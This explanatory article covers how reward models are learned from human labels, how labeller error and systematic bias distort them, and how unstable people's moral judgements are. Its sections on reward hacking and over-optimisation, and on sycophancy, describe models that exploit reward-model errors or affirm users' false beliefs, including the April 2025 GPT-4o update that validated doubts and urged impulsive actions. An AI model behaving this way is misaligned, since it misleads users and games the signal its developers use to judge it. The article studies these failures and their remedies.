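# Learning a reward from people's labels alone: labeller error, inconsistent preferences, and whose ethics the reward encodes

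## How does a system learn a reward from people's labels?

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that take a system's objective from human judgements. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a rule that scores what the system does. This score is the reward, and training adjusts the system's behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. Atari games have points and Go has a winner, which can serve as the reward, but most things people want from a machine have no built-in score. Nobody has a formula for considerate driving or tactful advice, though many people can tell a good example from a bad one. In reward learning, people judge examples of behaviour, a computer fits a function to their judgements, and the function then provides the reward.

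Researchers call the fitted function a reward model, and it is usually a neural network. Each human judgement used to fit it is a label, which may be a category (such as "unsafe"), a rating, or a choice between two options. The labeller gives the labels, the user is the person the system serves, and the developer is the organisation that builds the system and decides who labels what, and how. A user can also be a labeller, but often is not. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors gave the labels used to train simulated robots and Atari players. They read someone else's one- or two-sentence description of each task's goal, then used it to compare hundreds or thousands of pairs of short video clips.

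In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) separate learning what to achieve, which is done by the reward model, from learning how to achieve it, which is done by reinforcement learning. This separation helps if, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. For example, a person who cannot make a simulated robot do a backflip can still recognise one. Leike and colleagues consider one agent and one user, and set aside whose preferences the system should follow and how to trade off the preferences of different users. They claim that the approach is agnostic about ethics so long as people supply enough feedback. If they are right, moral values enter only through the labels, and not through the training that turns labels into behaviour.

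### From choices to a score

A choice between two options shows which one the labeller picked and carries no number. To get from choices to rewards, a developer needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952. It makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference in reward. For two options A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B),

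$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. With this lead of 1, the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of being the labeller's choice. A lead of 3 raises the chance to 95 per cent, and a lead of zero lowers it to 50 per cent. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change these chances, because the lead stays the same. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can therefore identify only differences in reward. Christiano and colleagues liken the scale to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

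Fitting a reward model means using the formula in reverse, to estimate rewards from choices. If labellers choose A over B in 75 comparisons out of 100, the best estimate of A's lead in reward is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Without the 25 choices of B, the estimate would grow without limit. Those 25 choices might be slips, one person's changes of mind, or the settled view of a minority with different values. The formula treats them all alike, as evidence that A and B are close in reward.

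In practice few pairs come up a hundred times, so the reward model has to generalise from features that many examples share. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labeller's actual choice. With a predicted lead of 1 for A, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chooses A and 1.31 if the labeller chooses B, so the least expected labels change the network most. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a labeller answers at random 10 per cent of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95 per cent however large the lead. In their experiments, people labelled less than one per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and most tasks needed between half an hour and five hours of human time.

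Developers of language models adopted the same scheme under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the standard pipeline, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the developer first trains a language model to imitate good answers that people have written, then collects comparisons between pairs of the model's own answers and fits a reward model to them. Finally, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the imitation-trained model, because an unchecked search for high scores tends to find answers that the reward model scores too highly by mistake. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives Bradley–Terry as the common model for the comparison data. Developers now supplement human labels with other signals, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a turn towards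 AI-generated feedback and towards automatically verified rewards in mathematics and programming. A program cannot check the answer to a contested moral question in the same way that it can check a sum.

### Labels for behaviour that has not happened

The methods so far collect labels on things a system has actually done, which is a problem when some of those things are dangerous. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives the examples of a robot that drives into a ditch and a system that writes an embarrassing email to its user's boss. With these methods, the robot has to drive into the ditch before anyone can label that as bad. Rare situations are also a problem, because they may never occur during training.

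*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to avoid both problems. Its algorithm, ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), constructs imaginary behaviour and asks the user to label it. A request to label a situation that has not occurred is a hypothetical query. ReQueST remains the clearest case of a system that learns almost entirely from such queries, and it has three steps.

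To build a model of the world, the researchers first let an agent act at random, without any user present, and record what happens. They then fit a generative model to these records, which estimates how likely different starting states are and what state tends to follow from each action. The model produces trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions that could plausibly occur, whether or not they ever have. In a car-racing game, for instance, it can produce a short video of a car leaving the road without any car in the game actually doing so.

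Most imaginary trajectories would teach the reward model very little, so ReQueST's second step is to search for useful ones. In every round, the search produces one trajectory for each of four criteria, and an adjustable term keeps them close to realistic behaviour.

- It looks for the trajectory about which the reward model is most uncertain. ReQueST estimates uncertainty with an ensemble: four neural networks that learn from the same labels but start from different random settings. Where the four disagree, a label is likely to change the reward model.
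- It looks for the trajectory with the highest predicted reward. Some of the behaviour that scores best will in fact be poor, and the user's label exposes the error before any agent can exploit it. Exploiting such an error is known as reward hacking.
- It looks for the trajectory with the lowest predicted reward. This brings unsafe behaviour into the data, where it would otherwise be scarce.
- It looks for the trajectory that differs most from everything the user has labelled already. Such novel queries matter most early on, when the ensemble's disagreements are a poor guide to what it has yet to learn.

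The user labels every transition in each trajectory, meaning each move from one state to the next, as good, neutral or unsafe. All four networks then train again on the enlarged set of labels. Each network gives a probability for each category for any transition, and ReQueST averages the four sets of probabilities and converts them into a single reward, using a constant that the developer fixed beforehand for each category. The rounds continue until the user is satisfied. The high-reward trajectories help the user decide when to stop, because they show what the reward model currently scores as best. If one of them shows a car cutting across the grass, the user knows that more labels are needed.

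An agent acts only in the third step. It plans by using the world model to compare possible action sequences of a fixed length, and picks the one with the highest total reward predicted by the reward model. It takes the first action in that sequence, then plans again from the resulting state. Because it can predict a crash before causing one, it may be able to avoid unsafe states it has never visited.

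### The trolley example

Reddy and colleagues explain the value of hypothetical queries with the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A train is heading towards people on a track. The conductor can let it continue or divert it onto another track, where it will harm anyone there. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their outcomes, wants the fewest people harmed. A deontologist, who judges actions by rules and duties, holds in this example that diverting harm onto somebody who was not in its path is wrong. The table shows which action each would label as right in four situations.

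| People on the current track | People on the other track | Consequentialist | Deontologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Stay | Stay |
| 5 | 0 | Divert | Divert |
| 0 | 5 | Stay | Stay |
| 5 | 1 | Divert | Stay |

If one person is ahead and five are on the other track, staying on course harms fewer people and follows the rule against diverting the train into a person. If the other track is empty, diverting saves everyone and doesn't break the rule. The two moral theories disagree only in the last row. Suppose a railway's ordinary records contain the situations in the first three rows but never the last. A reward that counts casualties and a reward that enforces the rule would then both fit every label, and a million more labels from the same situations would still fit both equally well.

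The trained system will still assign some reward to the missing case. That reward depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, which nobody chose and no labeller endorsed. This problem differs from bad data because every label is correct, but the labels don't determine the ethics of the missing case.

A hypothetical query can resolve this ambiguity. If some networks in the ensemble extrapolate towards counting casualties and others towards the rule, their predictions diverge in the five-against-one case. A search for the most uncertain trajectory should find that case for the user to label, and one label then distinguishes the two candidates. But four networks that happen to extrapolate alike will agree even though the data leaves the question open, and the search for uncertainty will miss it. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty in neural networks is hard to estimate,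 and include the search for novelty partly for that reason. They use the trolley problem only as an illustration and trained no reward model on moral dilemmas.

### What the experiments found

The experiments used three simpler tasks: recognising handwritten digits, steering a point across a flat map, and the car-racing game. The map task bears most directly on safety. The map has a goal region near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. The agent starts at the lower left during training, but in the test it starts at the upper right, with the trap in its way. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines that gathered queries from real behaviour in the training setting. One baseline followed the current reward model, and the other acted at random.

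ReQueST's reward model classified 100 per cent of the unsafe states as unsafe, and the agent that used it never entered the trap. The baselines' reward models classified none of them as unsafe, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. In Leike and Reddy's published results, ReQueST's agent reached the goal in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of attempts, while the baselines never reached it. Early in training, ReQueST's reward model wrongly extended the good region up and to the right, past the goal. The queries for high predicted reward clustered in that empty corner until the user's "neutral" labels corrected the error.

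These figures show that the mechanism works under conditions that favour it. The researchers placed the trap where the baselines would rarely go, and they call the baselines' failure unsurprising. They also wrote the map's movement rules by hand, so making a hypothetical query just meant picking a point on the map to be labelled. When the test began from the same place as training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. Car racing was harder because the input was images and the world model had to be learned. ReQueST beat the baselines there, even though the training and test settings were the same. The baselines' queries were too alike and seldom showed a car off the road. Removing the queries chosen for low predicted reward reduced performance most in car racing, whereas on the map only removing the uncertainty queries reduced it.

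These experiments used simulated users instead of people. A program that knew the true reward returned the correct category for each transition. On the map, it checked whether a point lay inside the goal, inside the trap or outside both. The labels therefore had none of the errors people can make when they are tired, misread a picture or are unsure whether the edge of the trap counts.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) later used human labellers. Contractors applied good, neutral and unsafe labels to imagined episodes in which an agent collects apples in a three-dimensional arena, in one version with a cliff at the edge. Only about 10 of the first 500 imagined episodes showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had almost nothing to learn the task from, and the resulting agent barely managed one apple out of three. The method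 worked better when contractors instead drew a curve for the reward at each moment of a clip. That agent averaged two apples, and the whole procedure caused between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, whose agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge.

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) returned to car racing with a real user and found a similar weakness. The user took about seven seconds to compare two imagined clips, but less than two to give a three-way label. Yet once labelling went past twenty minutes, comparisons produced a better driver for the same amount of the user's time. ReQueST's search for informative queries was also slow, taking more than three minutes of computing for each 50-step clip. Kazantzidis and colleagues got more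 varied clips by letting the user drive in the learned simulator for five minutes.

People can evidently label imagined behaviour well enough to train a working agent. But in both studies the instructions defined a good label. Rahtz and colleagues told their contractors to draw the curve according to the distance to the nearest apple, and to make it negative near the cliff. The protocol in the car-racing study specified which clip to prefer, such as the one where the car stays on the road. Labellers in both studies were applying a given standard, and the researchers could say which labels were correct.

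Reddy and colleagues assume in their abstract that the "user knows the rewards and unsafe states". They concede that this assumption may fail for tasks such as managing public transport or planning a long course of drug treatment, where a person may be unable to evaluate what the agent does. Rahtz and colleagues make the narrower assumption that people can recognise an unsafe state when they see one, but they also expect this to become less reliable as systems find ways of causing harm that people cannot detect.

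The assumption requires the user to have the right reward in mind and to report it correctly in every label. A simulated user meets both conditions by construction, so experiments with simulated users cannot test either. ReQueST relies on these conditions more than the earlier work did, because it fits the labels as given, without the 10 per cent allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues made. When asked to weigh five people against one, a simulated user answers according to its true reward. A person might hesitate, misread the picture, or give an answer they would take back a few days later, and ReQueST would treat that answer as a correct report of what they value.

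## What do wrong labels do to the learned reward?

A label is wrong if it departs from the judgement the developer wanted to collect, such as which of two answers is more accurate. Labellers click the wrong button, misread answers, and sometimes lack the knowledge to judge them. Changes of mind and honest disagreements between people don't count as wrong labels here. The damage depends on how many labels are wrong and where they fall. If mistakes are equally common everywhere and go either way, the learned reward differs less between options but still ranks them correctly. If mistakes cluster in one kind of question or lean in one direction, the reward model can rank the wrong option higher, and more labels of the same kind won't fix it.

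### Mistakes that fall either way

Suppose that a labeller has a true preference in every comparison but records the opposite with probability e. Let p be the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing A without any mistakes. A becomes the recorded choice if the labeller prefers A and records it correctly, or prefers B and slips. The probability of seeing A in the data is therefore

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

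With a true lead of 2 for A, p is 0.88. If the labeller flips one label in five, q is 0.73. A reward model trained only on the recorded choices, with no allowance for mistakes, learns a lead of about 0.99, half the true one. The table repeats the calculation for other leads.

| True lead of A | A's share of choices without mistakes | A's share with 20% flips | Learned lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
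| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 80% | 1.39 |

The order of the options survives at any error rate below 50 per cent, because q is above one half whenever p is. But large leads shrink by a greater proportion than small ones. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, small leads keep about 60 per cent of their size, while large ones level off at 1.39 because no option can win more than 80 per cent of its recorded comparisons on average.

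This ceiling matters for rare disasters. An action with a guaranteed gain of 2 and a one-in-four chance of losing 10 is a bad bet under the true rewards, because its expected value is −0.5. Under the learned rewards, the gain is 0.99 and the possible loss is only 1.39, so the expected value is about +0.64 and the system takes the risk.

More labels do not restore the lost size of the reward gap. They bring the estimate closer to 0.99 instead of 2, although they do give stronger evidence of which option is ahead. When two options are closely matched and 20 per cent of labels are flipped, it takes about 2.8 times as many labels to be as confident of the order as it would without mistakes.

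### Mistakes that cluster

Some qualities of an answer are harder to judge than others. If a chatbot user reports chest pain, one answer might bluntly tell them to call an ambulance, while another soothes them and suggests rest. Almost anyone can tell whether an answer is soothing, but it takes some medical knowledge to tell whether it is safe.

Suppose the true reward gives safety a weight of 2 and comfort a weight of 1.2, and adds the two. The developer collects some comparisons between answers that differ only in safety, and others between answers that differ only in comfort. If labellers flip 20 per cent of the safety comparisons by mistake, at random, and none of the comfort comparisons, the learned weights are 0.99 for safety and 1.2 for comfort. The true reward scores a blunt, safe answer 0.8 above a soothing, harmful one, but the learned reward scores the harmful answer 0.21 higher,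 even though no labeller valued comfort above safety.

Direct comparisons between the two answers would work against this. Even with 20 per cent of labels flipped, labellers would record the safe answer as better in about 61 per cent of these comparisons, which implies a lead of 0.46 for the safe answer. The fitted weights would then be a compromise between conflicting evidence and would depend on how many direct comparisons the dataset held.

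Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, expect preference data to show this kind of clustering, because complex or ambiguous prompts provoke more disagreement. They also show that if the label on an answer has a probability ρ of being wrong, the expected penalty in training is (1 − ρ) times the penalty against the true label plus ρ times the penalty against a wrong one. Training therefore pulls the reward towards wrong labels most strongly where people find the answers hardest to judge.

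### Errors that lean one way

When people are equally likely to choose either of two answers, random label flips leave that probability at 50 per cent, but systematic errors move it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) models this effect as a mixture. If a fraction f of the labels come from people under an influence that shifts their choice probability by δ, the overall probability moves from p to p + fδ. For example, if the influence affects a fifth of the labels and shifts the choice probability by 15 percentage points, the overall probability moves from 50 to 53 per cent, and the favoured answer's learned reward is 0.12 higher than the other's.

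Nobody would notice the influence in a sample of 100 labels, because chance alone typically moves the result by about five points. With 10,000 labels, chance moves it by only half a point, and the learner assigns high confidence to a preference that the labellers would not have shown without the influence. Comparing labellers with one another, a common quality check, does not expose the error if they all err in the same direction.

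Labellers who work for the same contractor, under the same conditions, may also give correlated answers. Correlation doesn't change the size of the shift, but it reduces the amount of independent information the developer gets. By a standard formula from survey statistics, 1,000 labellers in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who label for RLHF.

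Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who label under sustained psychological strain, for instance after long exposure to material about violence or self-harm, come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation. They present this as a hypothesis and have no direct evidence of it in preference labelling. Most of what they cite comes from content moderation, where researchers and journalists have documented strain, heavy workloads and little support.

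Their proposed audit tests predictions that could prove false. If the hypothesis is right, labellers' preference for validating answers should grow with their cumulative exposure to such material. Models trained on their labels should validate users mainly on prompts about distress or loneliness, and respond almost normally to neutral questions. A model deliberately trained to be warm should be warmer on all prompts. Labels that stay stable over time, after allowing for changes in topic, model version and instructions, would count against the hypothesis.

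Only the companies with the labelling records can test the prediction about exposure, because the test requires each labeller's history. Outsiders can examine what the models write, but a positive result would be hard to interpret, because a company could produce the same pattern with contented labellers by deliberately training its model to respond emotionally to distressed users.

### How many labels are wrong?

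Researchers can't count wrong labels without knowing the right ones, so they estimate the number. They train a classifier on part of a dataset, use it to predict the remaining labels, and flag those that differ from its confident predictions. Pan and colleagues did this for five public preference datasets with Cleanlab, an open-source library. It flagged 3.6 per cent of the labels in HelpSteer, a set of human ratings from Nvidia, and 39 per cent in HH-RLHF, a much larger set of human comparisons of chatbot answers. It flagged almost 48 per cent in SHP, which also has human labels, and 6 per cent in UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model.

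The estimated 125,000 wrong labels in HH-RLHF are not necessarily mistakes by its labellers. If an option's true lead is only 0.4, labellers whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model will pick the other option 40 per cent of the time, and each of those choices contradicts the best available prediction. A dataset with many close comparisons therefore looks noisy even if no labeller made a mistake, and so does one that includes a minority with different values. The format of the data may add to the count. Pan and colleagues score answers one at a time, while HH-RLHF records which of two answers won. If the classifier took the loser of each pair to be a bad answer, it would flag good answers that had lost to better ones.

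A low estimated error rate can also be misleading, because a classifier learns any regularities in the labels, including systematic mistakes. If labellers consistently favour longer answers, the classifier will learn to predict that preference and may then flag a careful labeller's choice of a short answer as an error. A strong systematic error can therefore lower the estimated error rate.

### Correcting the loss

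A developer who knows e can build the flip formula into the reward model's predictions. Let d be the predicted lead of the option that the labeller chose, and σ(d) the Bradley–Terry probability of that choice. The ordinary penalty is −ln σ(d). The noise-corrected penalty is

$$-\ln\big[(1-e)\,\sigma(d) + e\,(1-\sigma(d))\big]$$

With e set to 0.2, the correction recovers the true lead of 2 from a recorded share of 73 per cent. It also limits the influence of any single label. If the reward model predicts a lead of 5 for A and the labeller chooses B, the ordinary penalty is about 5 and the corrected one about 1.6, because the correction allows for the label being a mistake. Christiano and colleagues allow for random answers 10 per cent of the time, which is the same correction with e at 0.05, since half of all random answers happen to be right.

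The result is sensitive to e. If the true flip rate is 20 per cent, the learned lead is 1.3 instead of 2 when the developer assumes 10 per cent, and 3.1 when the developer assumes 25 per cent. If the developer assumes 30 per cent, no finite lead fits the data, because no option should then win more than 70 per cent of its comparisons, and the leading option won more than that.

Correcting for a single average error rate does not help when mistakes are clustered. In the chest-pain example, with equal numbers of safety and warmth comparisons, the average flip rate is 10 per cent. Correcting both weights for that rate gives 1.30 for avoiding harm and 1.63 for comfort, so the order is still wrong and the gap is wider. The learner needs a separate error rate for each kind of question, but it may not be able to infer these rates from the choices. For a single pair, a lead of 2 with 20 per cent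 flips produces the same data as a lead of 0.99 with none.

More general methods estimate a noise transition matrix, a table of the probabilities that each true label is recorded as each possible label. Pan and colleagues warn that these estimates can be brittle in reward modelling, where identifying the matrix accurately is mathematically difficult.

Some developers ask labellers how strongly they prefer an answer and convert the reply into a probability. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one version in which "significantly better" counts as a 95 per cent chance that the answer is preferable, and "negligibly better" as 65 per cent. This is mathematically similar to assuming an error rate of 5 or 35 per cent, and it pushes the preferred answer's lead in reward towards about 2.9 or 0.6. But the developer chooses these percentages without measuring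 how often labellers make mistakes. Afsharrad and colleagues object that the percentages aren't based on a model of how people give ratings, and propose learning the boundaries between the levels of preference from the data.

Another approach is to leave suspect labels out of training. Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the reward model's predictions for answers of similar meaning and drops labels that fit badly. The estimated noise rate determines the share dropped, which would be 39 per cent of the data on HH-RLHF.

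Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM on three datasets with low estimated noise, flipping labels only in the training data. On HelpSteer, an uncorrected reward model explained 9 per cent of the variation in the test labels. A standard loss correction raised this to 12 per cent, the best of the other methods reached 28 per cent, and SelectiveRM reached 31 per cent. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgements, the figures were 64, 67, 75 and 77 per cent, in the same order. Pan and colleagues then used the reward models to train language models, and an AI judge rated the results on safety tests. The gains on these tests were smaller. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, the safety score of a model from the Qwen family rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

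Recent methods undo a good part of the damage from artificially flipped labels, though loss correction alone undoes little of it. The experiments are weaker evidence about how these methods handle the mistakes people actually make. Pan and colleagues' filter relies on correct labels being more consistent with their neighbours than wrong ones, and they concede that this could fail if the errors resemble a genuine pattern, as systematic errors do. The filter may also drop a correct but unusual judgement, because it cannot distinguish one from a mistake.

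### Why optimisation finds the overestimates

A reward model with small errors can still produce badly behaved systems, because training selects answers by their scores. Suppose 100 candidate answers are equally good, and the reward model's errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A randomly chosen answer is as likely to be scored too low as too high, but the highest-scoring answer is the one with the largest error in its favour, and its score is on average 2.5 too high. With 1,000 candidates, the average overestimate is 3.2. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers is called best-of-N selection, and reinforcement learning has a similar effect on a larger scale.

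The penalty for drifting away from the original language model limits this selection. With an ideal optimiser, the probability of each answer after training is proportional to its original probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, where r is the learned reward and β is the pressure to score highly, which is larger when the penalty is weaker. The 0.12 lead that came from a three-point shift in the labels multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by 1.13 when β is 1 and by 3.3 when β is 10.

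Over-optimisation occurs when the learned reward keeps rising while the quality people care about declines. Gao and colleagues showed this in 2022 in synthetic experiments that used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe how, in these experiments, the learned reward kept rising after the larger model's score had begun to fall.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures to noisy labels combined with the tendency of neural networks to learn shortcuts. A common shortcut is length. If longer answers won slightly more often, a reward model may credit length itself, and a language model can then raise its score by writing more. The paper's reward model builds each score from a few non-negative factors and pushes most of the others towards zero, so that incidental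 features can contribute less. The paper reports that this substantially reduces over-optimisation compared with strong alternatives.

### When labels favour agreement

The best-studied systematic bias in labels favours sycophancy, which means affirming a user's belief even when it is false or unwise. Sharma and colleagues found in existing preference data that people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views, even after controlling for truthfulness. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when such a preference makes a model more sycophantic after training than before.

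They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. Let a be the share of agreeing answers before training. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ its average over the correcting ones. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

$$\frac{a(1-a)(m_1 - m_0)}{a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0}$$

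Suppose a model agrees with false claims 30 per cent of the time (a = 0.3), and the reward scores every agreeing answer 0.5 above every correcting one. Labellers would produce this gap if they chose the agreeing answer in 62 per cent of comparisons. With the same labels, agreement rises to 41 per cent when β is 1 and to 76 per cent when β is 4. If the model almost never agrees with false claims before training, a(1 − a) is close to zero and training has little agreement to amplify.

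Under light optimisation, the direction of the change depends only on whether agreeing or correcting answers have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues relate these averages to the labels using what they call the mixed-pair bias. For every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they convert the share of labellers who prefer the agreeing answer into a Bradley–Terry lead, then average these leads. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the data, a positive average means the reward favours agreement.

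Light optimisation can reduce sycophancy even when labellers prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons. Suppose the agreeing answer gets 55 per cent of the choices in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5 per cent in the tenth. Its average lead is then −0.11, so light optimisation reduces sycophancy. Heavy optimisation can have a different effect, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores may dominate $m_1$ even when agreeing answers score worse on average.

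Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge to a first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Best-of-N selection then made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) restates the theorem as a claim that any reward model trained on agreement-biased data will amplify sycophancy. This is too broad, because the guarantee covers only reward models that fit the labels well, under light optimisation.

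The experiment measured the reward models' preferences but did not trace them to particular labels, so the evidence linking labellers to the reward comes from the mathematics and earlier findings like Sharma's. Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for the labellers' bias. An agreeable answer may feel more supportive, or the labeller may share the user's misconception. If the second explanation matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. They have not tested this conjecture.

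Their remedy subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim, just enough to keep agreement at its original rate. In the example above, subtracting 0.5 returns the rate to 30 per cent. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they have not trained a model with it. The remedy also requires a reliable detector of agreement with false claims. Agreement is often implicit, and training a language model to score highly may produce wording that the detector misses.

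### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

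The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback. Someone who presses thumbs-up is usually judging an answer to their own question, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most sycophantic labels.

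The case fits their theory but does not test it, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including the use of fresher data and the model's memory of past conversations. OpenAI published no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs data, and it called its own explanation an early assessment.

Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new model. But such trials, like the reward, count thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with users' side-by-side preferences. Because both rely on users' approval, they share a bias, and the trial will tend to pass a model that has learned to exploit it. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company launched it anyway because of the positive signals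 from users. It has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and will block a launch on qualitative evidence even when user trials look good.

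## Do people give the same moral answer twice?

Most labelling projects ask each person each question only once, so nobody learns whether the person would answer differently later. In studies that repeat the question, people nearly always give the same answer to easy moral cases, but on hard ones they give a different answer from their usual one roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the time.

These changes are harder to interpret than the wrong labels in the previous section. Someone who favours one patient on Monday and another on Thursday may have made a mistake, may have no firm view, or may have changed their mind after thinking again.

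### Choosing who gets a kidney

The two main studies concern kidney transplants, where patients outnumber donated organs. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of fictional patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. In their first study, the patients differed in life expectancy gained, child dependents, drinking before diagnosis and past crimes. In the second, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity.

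Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers swapped the patients between left and right and reordered the features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They chose three of the six pairs so that almost everyone would agree, and the other three to divide people. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but the results include only the 19 and 52 who answered at least 300 of the 600 questions.

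Response stability measures how often a person agrees with themselves about one case:

$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{times the person gave their own most frequent answer}}{\text{times the person saw the case}}$$

Someone who sees a case ten times and picks patient A eight times has a stability of 80 per cent and an instability of 20 per cent. Stability cannot fall below 50 per cent, and a person who tossed a coin every time would average about 62 per cent over ten presentations. Instability understates how often two answers conflict. Of the 45 possible pairs among the first person's ten answers, 16 contain one A and one B, so a developer who asked that person twice would get contradictory labels about 36 per cent of the time.

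In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, average stability was at least 99 per cent on each uncontroversial pair and between 86 and 88 per cent on the controversial ones. In the first study, only one pair really divided people, and stability on it was 90 per cent. The abstract gives 10 to 18 per cent as the rate of change on controversial cases, but the averages for individual cases imply about 10 to 14 per cent. Some participants split their answers to a controversial pair evenly, while others always gave the same answer. Only 5 of the 52 were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

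Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with many more people. They analysed 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, including 132 who completed all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Each patient had eight features, and six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, four favoured each. Average instability ranged from 6 to 20 per cent across the six pairs.

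People also change their moral answers in cases that do not involve kidneys. Boerstler and colleagues cite *How Stable Are Moral Judgments?*, a 2023 paper by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong on sacrificial dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which participants judge whether someone should sacrifice some people to save others. Between 8 and 20 per cent of participants reversed their view. This range is not directly comparable with the kidney figures, because it counts people who reversed, whereas the kidney figures count answers. The dilemmas also involve judging whether to act at all, while a kidney case involves choosing between two actions.

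### Which answers change?

People change their answers most often when the choice is close. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each feature, then summed the weighted features to give each patient a priority score. On the controversial pairs in the second study, answers were more stable when the gap between the two patients' scores was larger (a correlation of 0.43). Keswani and colleagues found the same pattern, and also that people who considered more features gave less stable answers.

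Haste is a poor explanation for inconsistent answers. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice on all three controversial pairs. On one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds for these answers and 9.1 for their usual ones. Participants also had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time. The number of differences between patients doesn't account for much either, since one pair that differed on all five features had a stability of 99 per cent. These findings are correlational, because neither study experimentally varied the possible causes.

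Under the Bradley–Terry model, a stability of 86 per cent corresponds to a difference in reward of about 1.8 between the two options, and a stability of 99 per cent to a difference of 4.6, so inconsistent answers help to show how strong a preference is. But the developer can see the inconsistency only by asking the same question more than once. A single label doesn't show whether the choice was close or easy, and methods such as ReQueST tend to select close choices.

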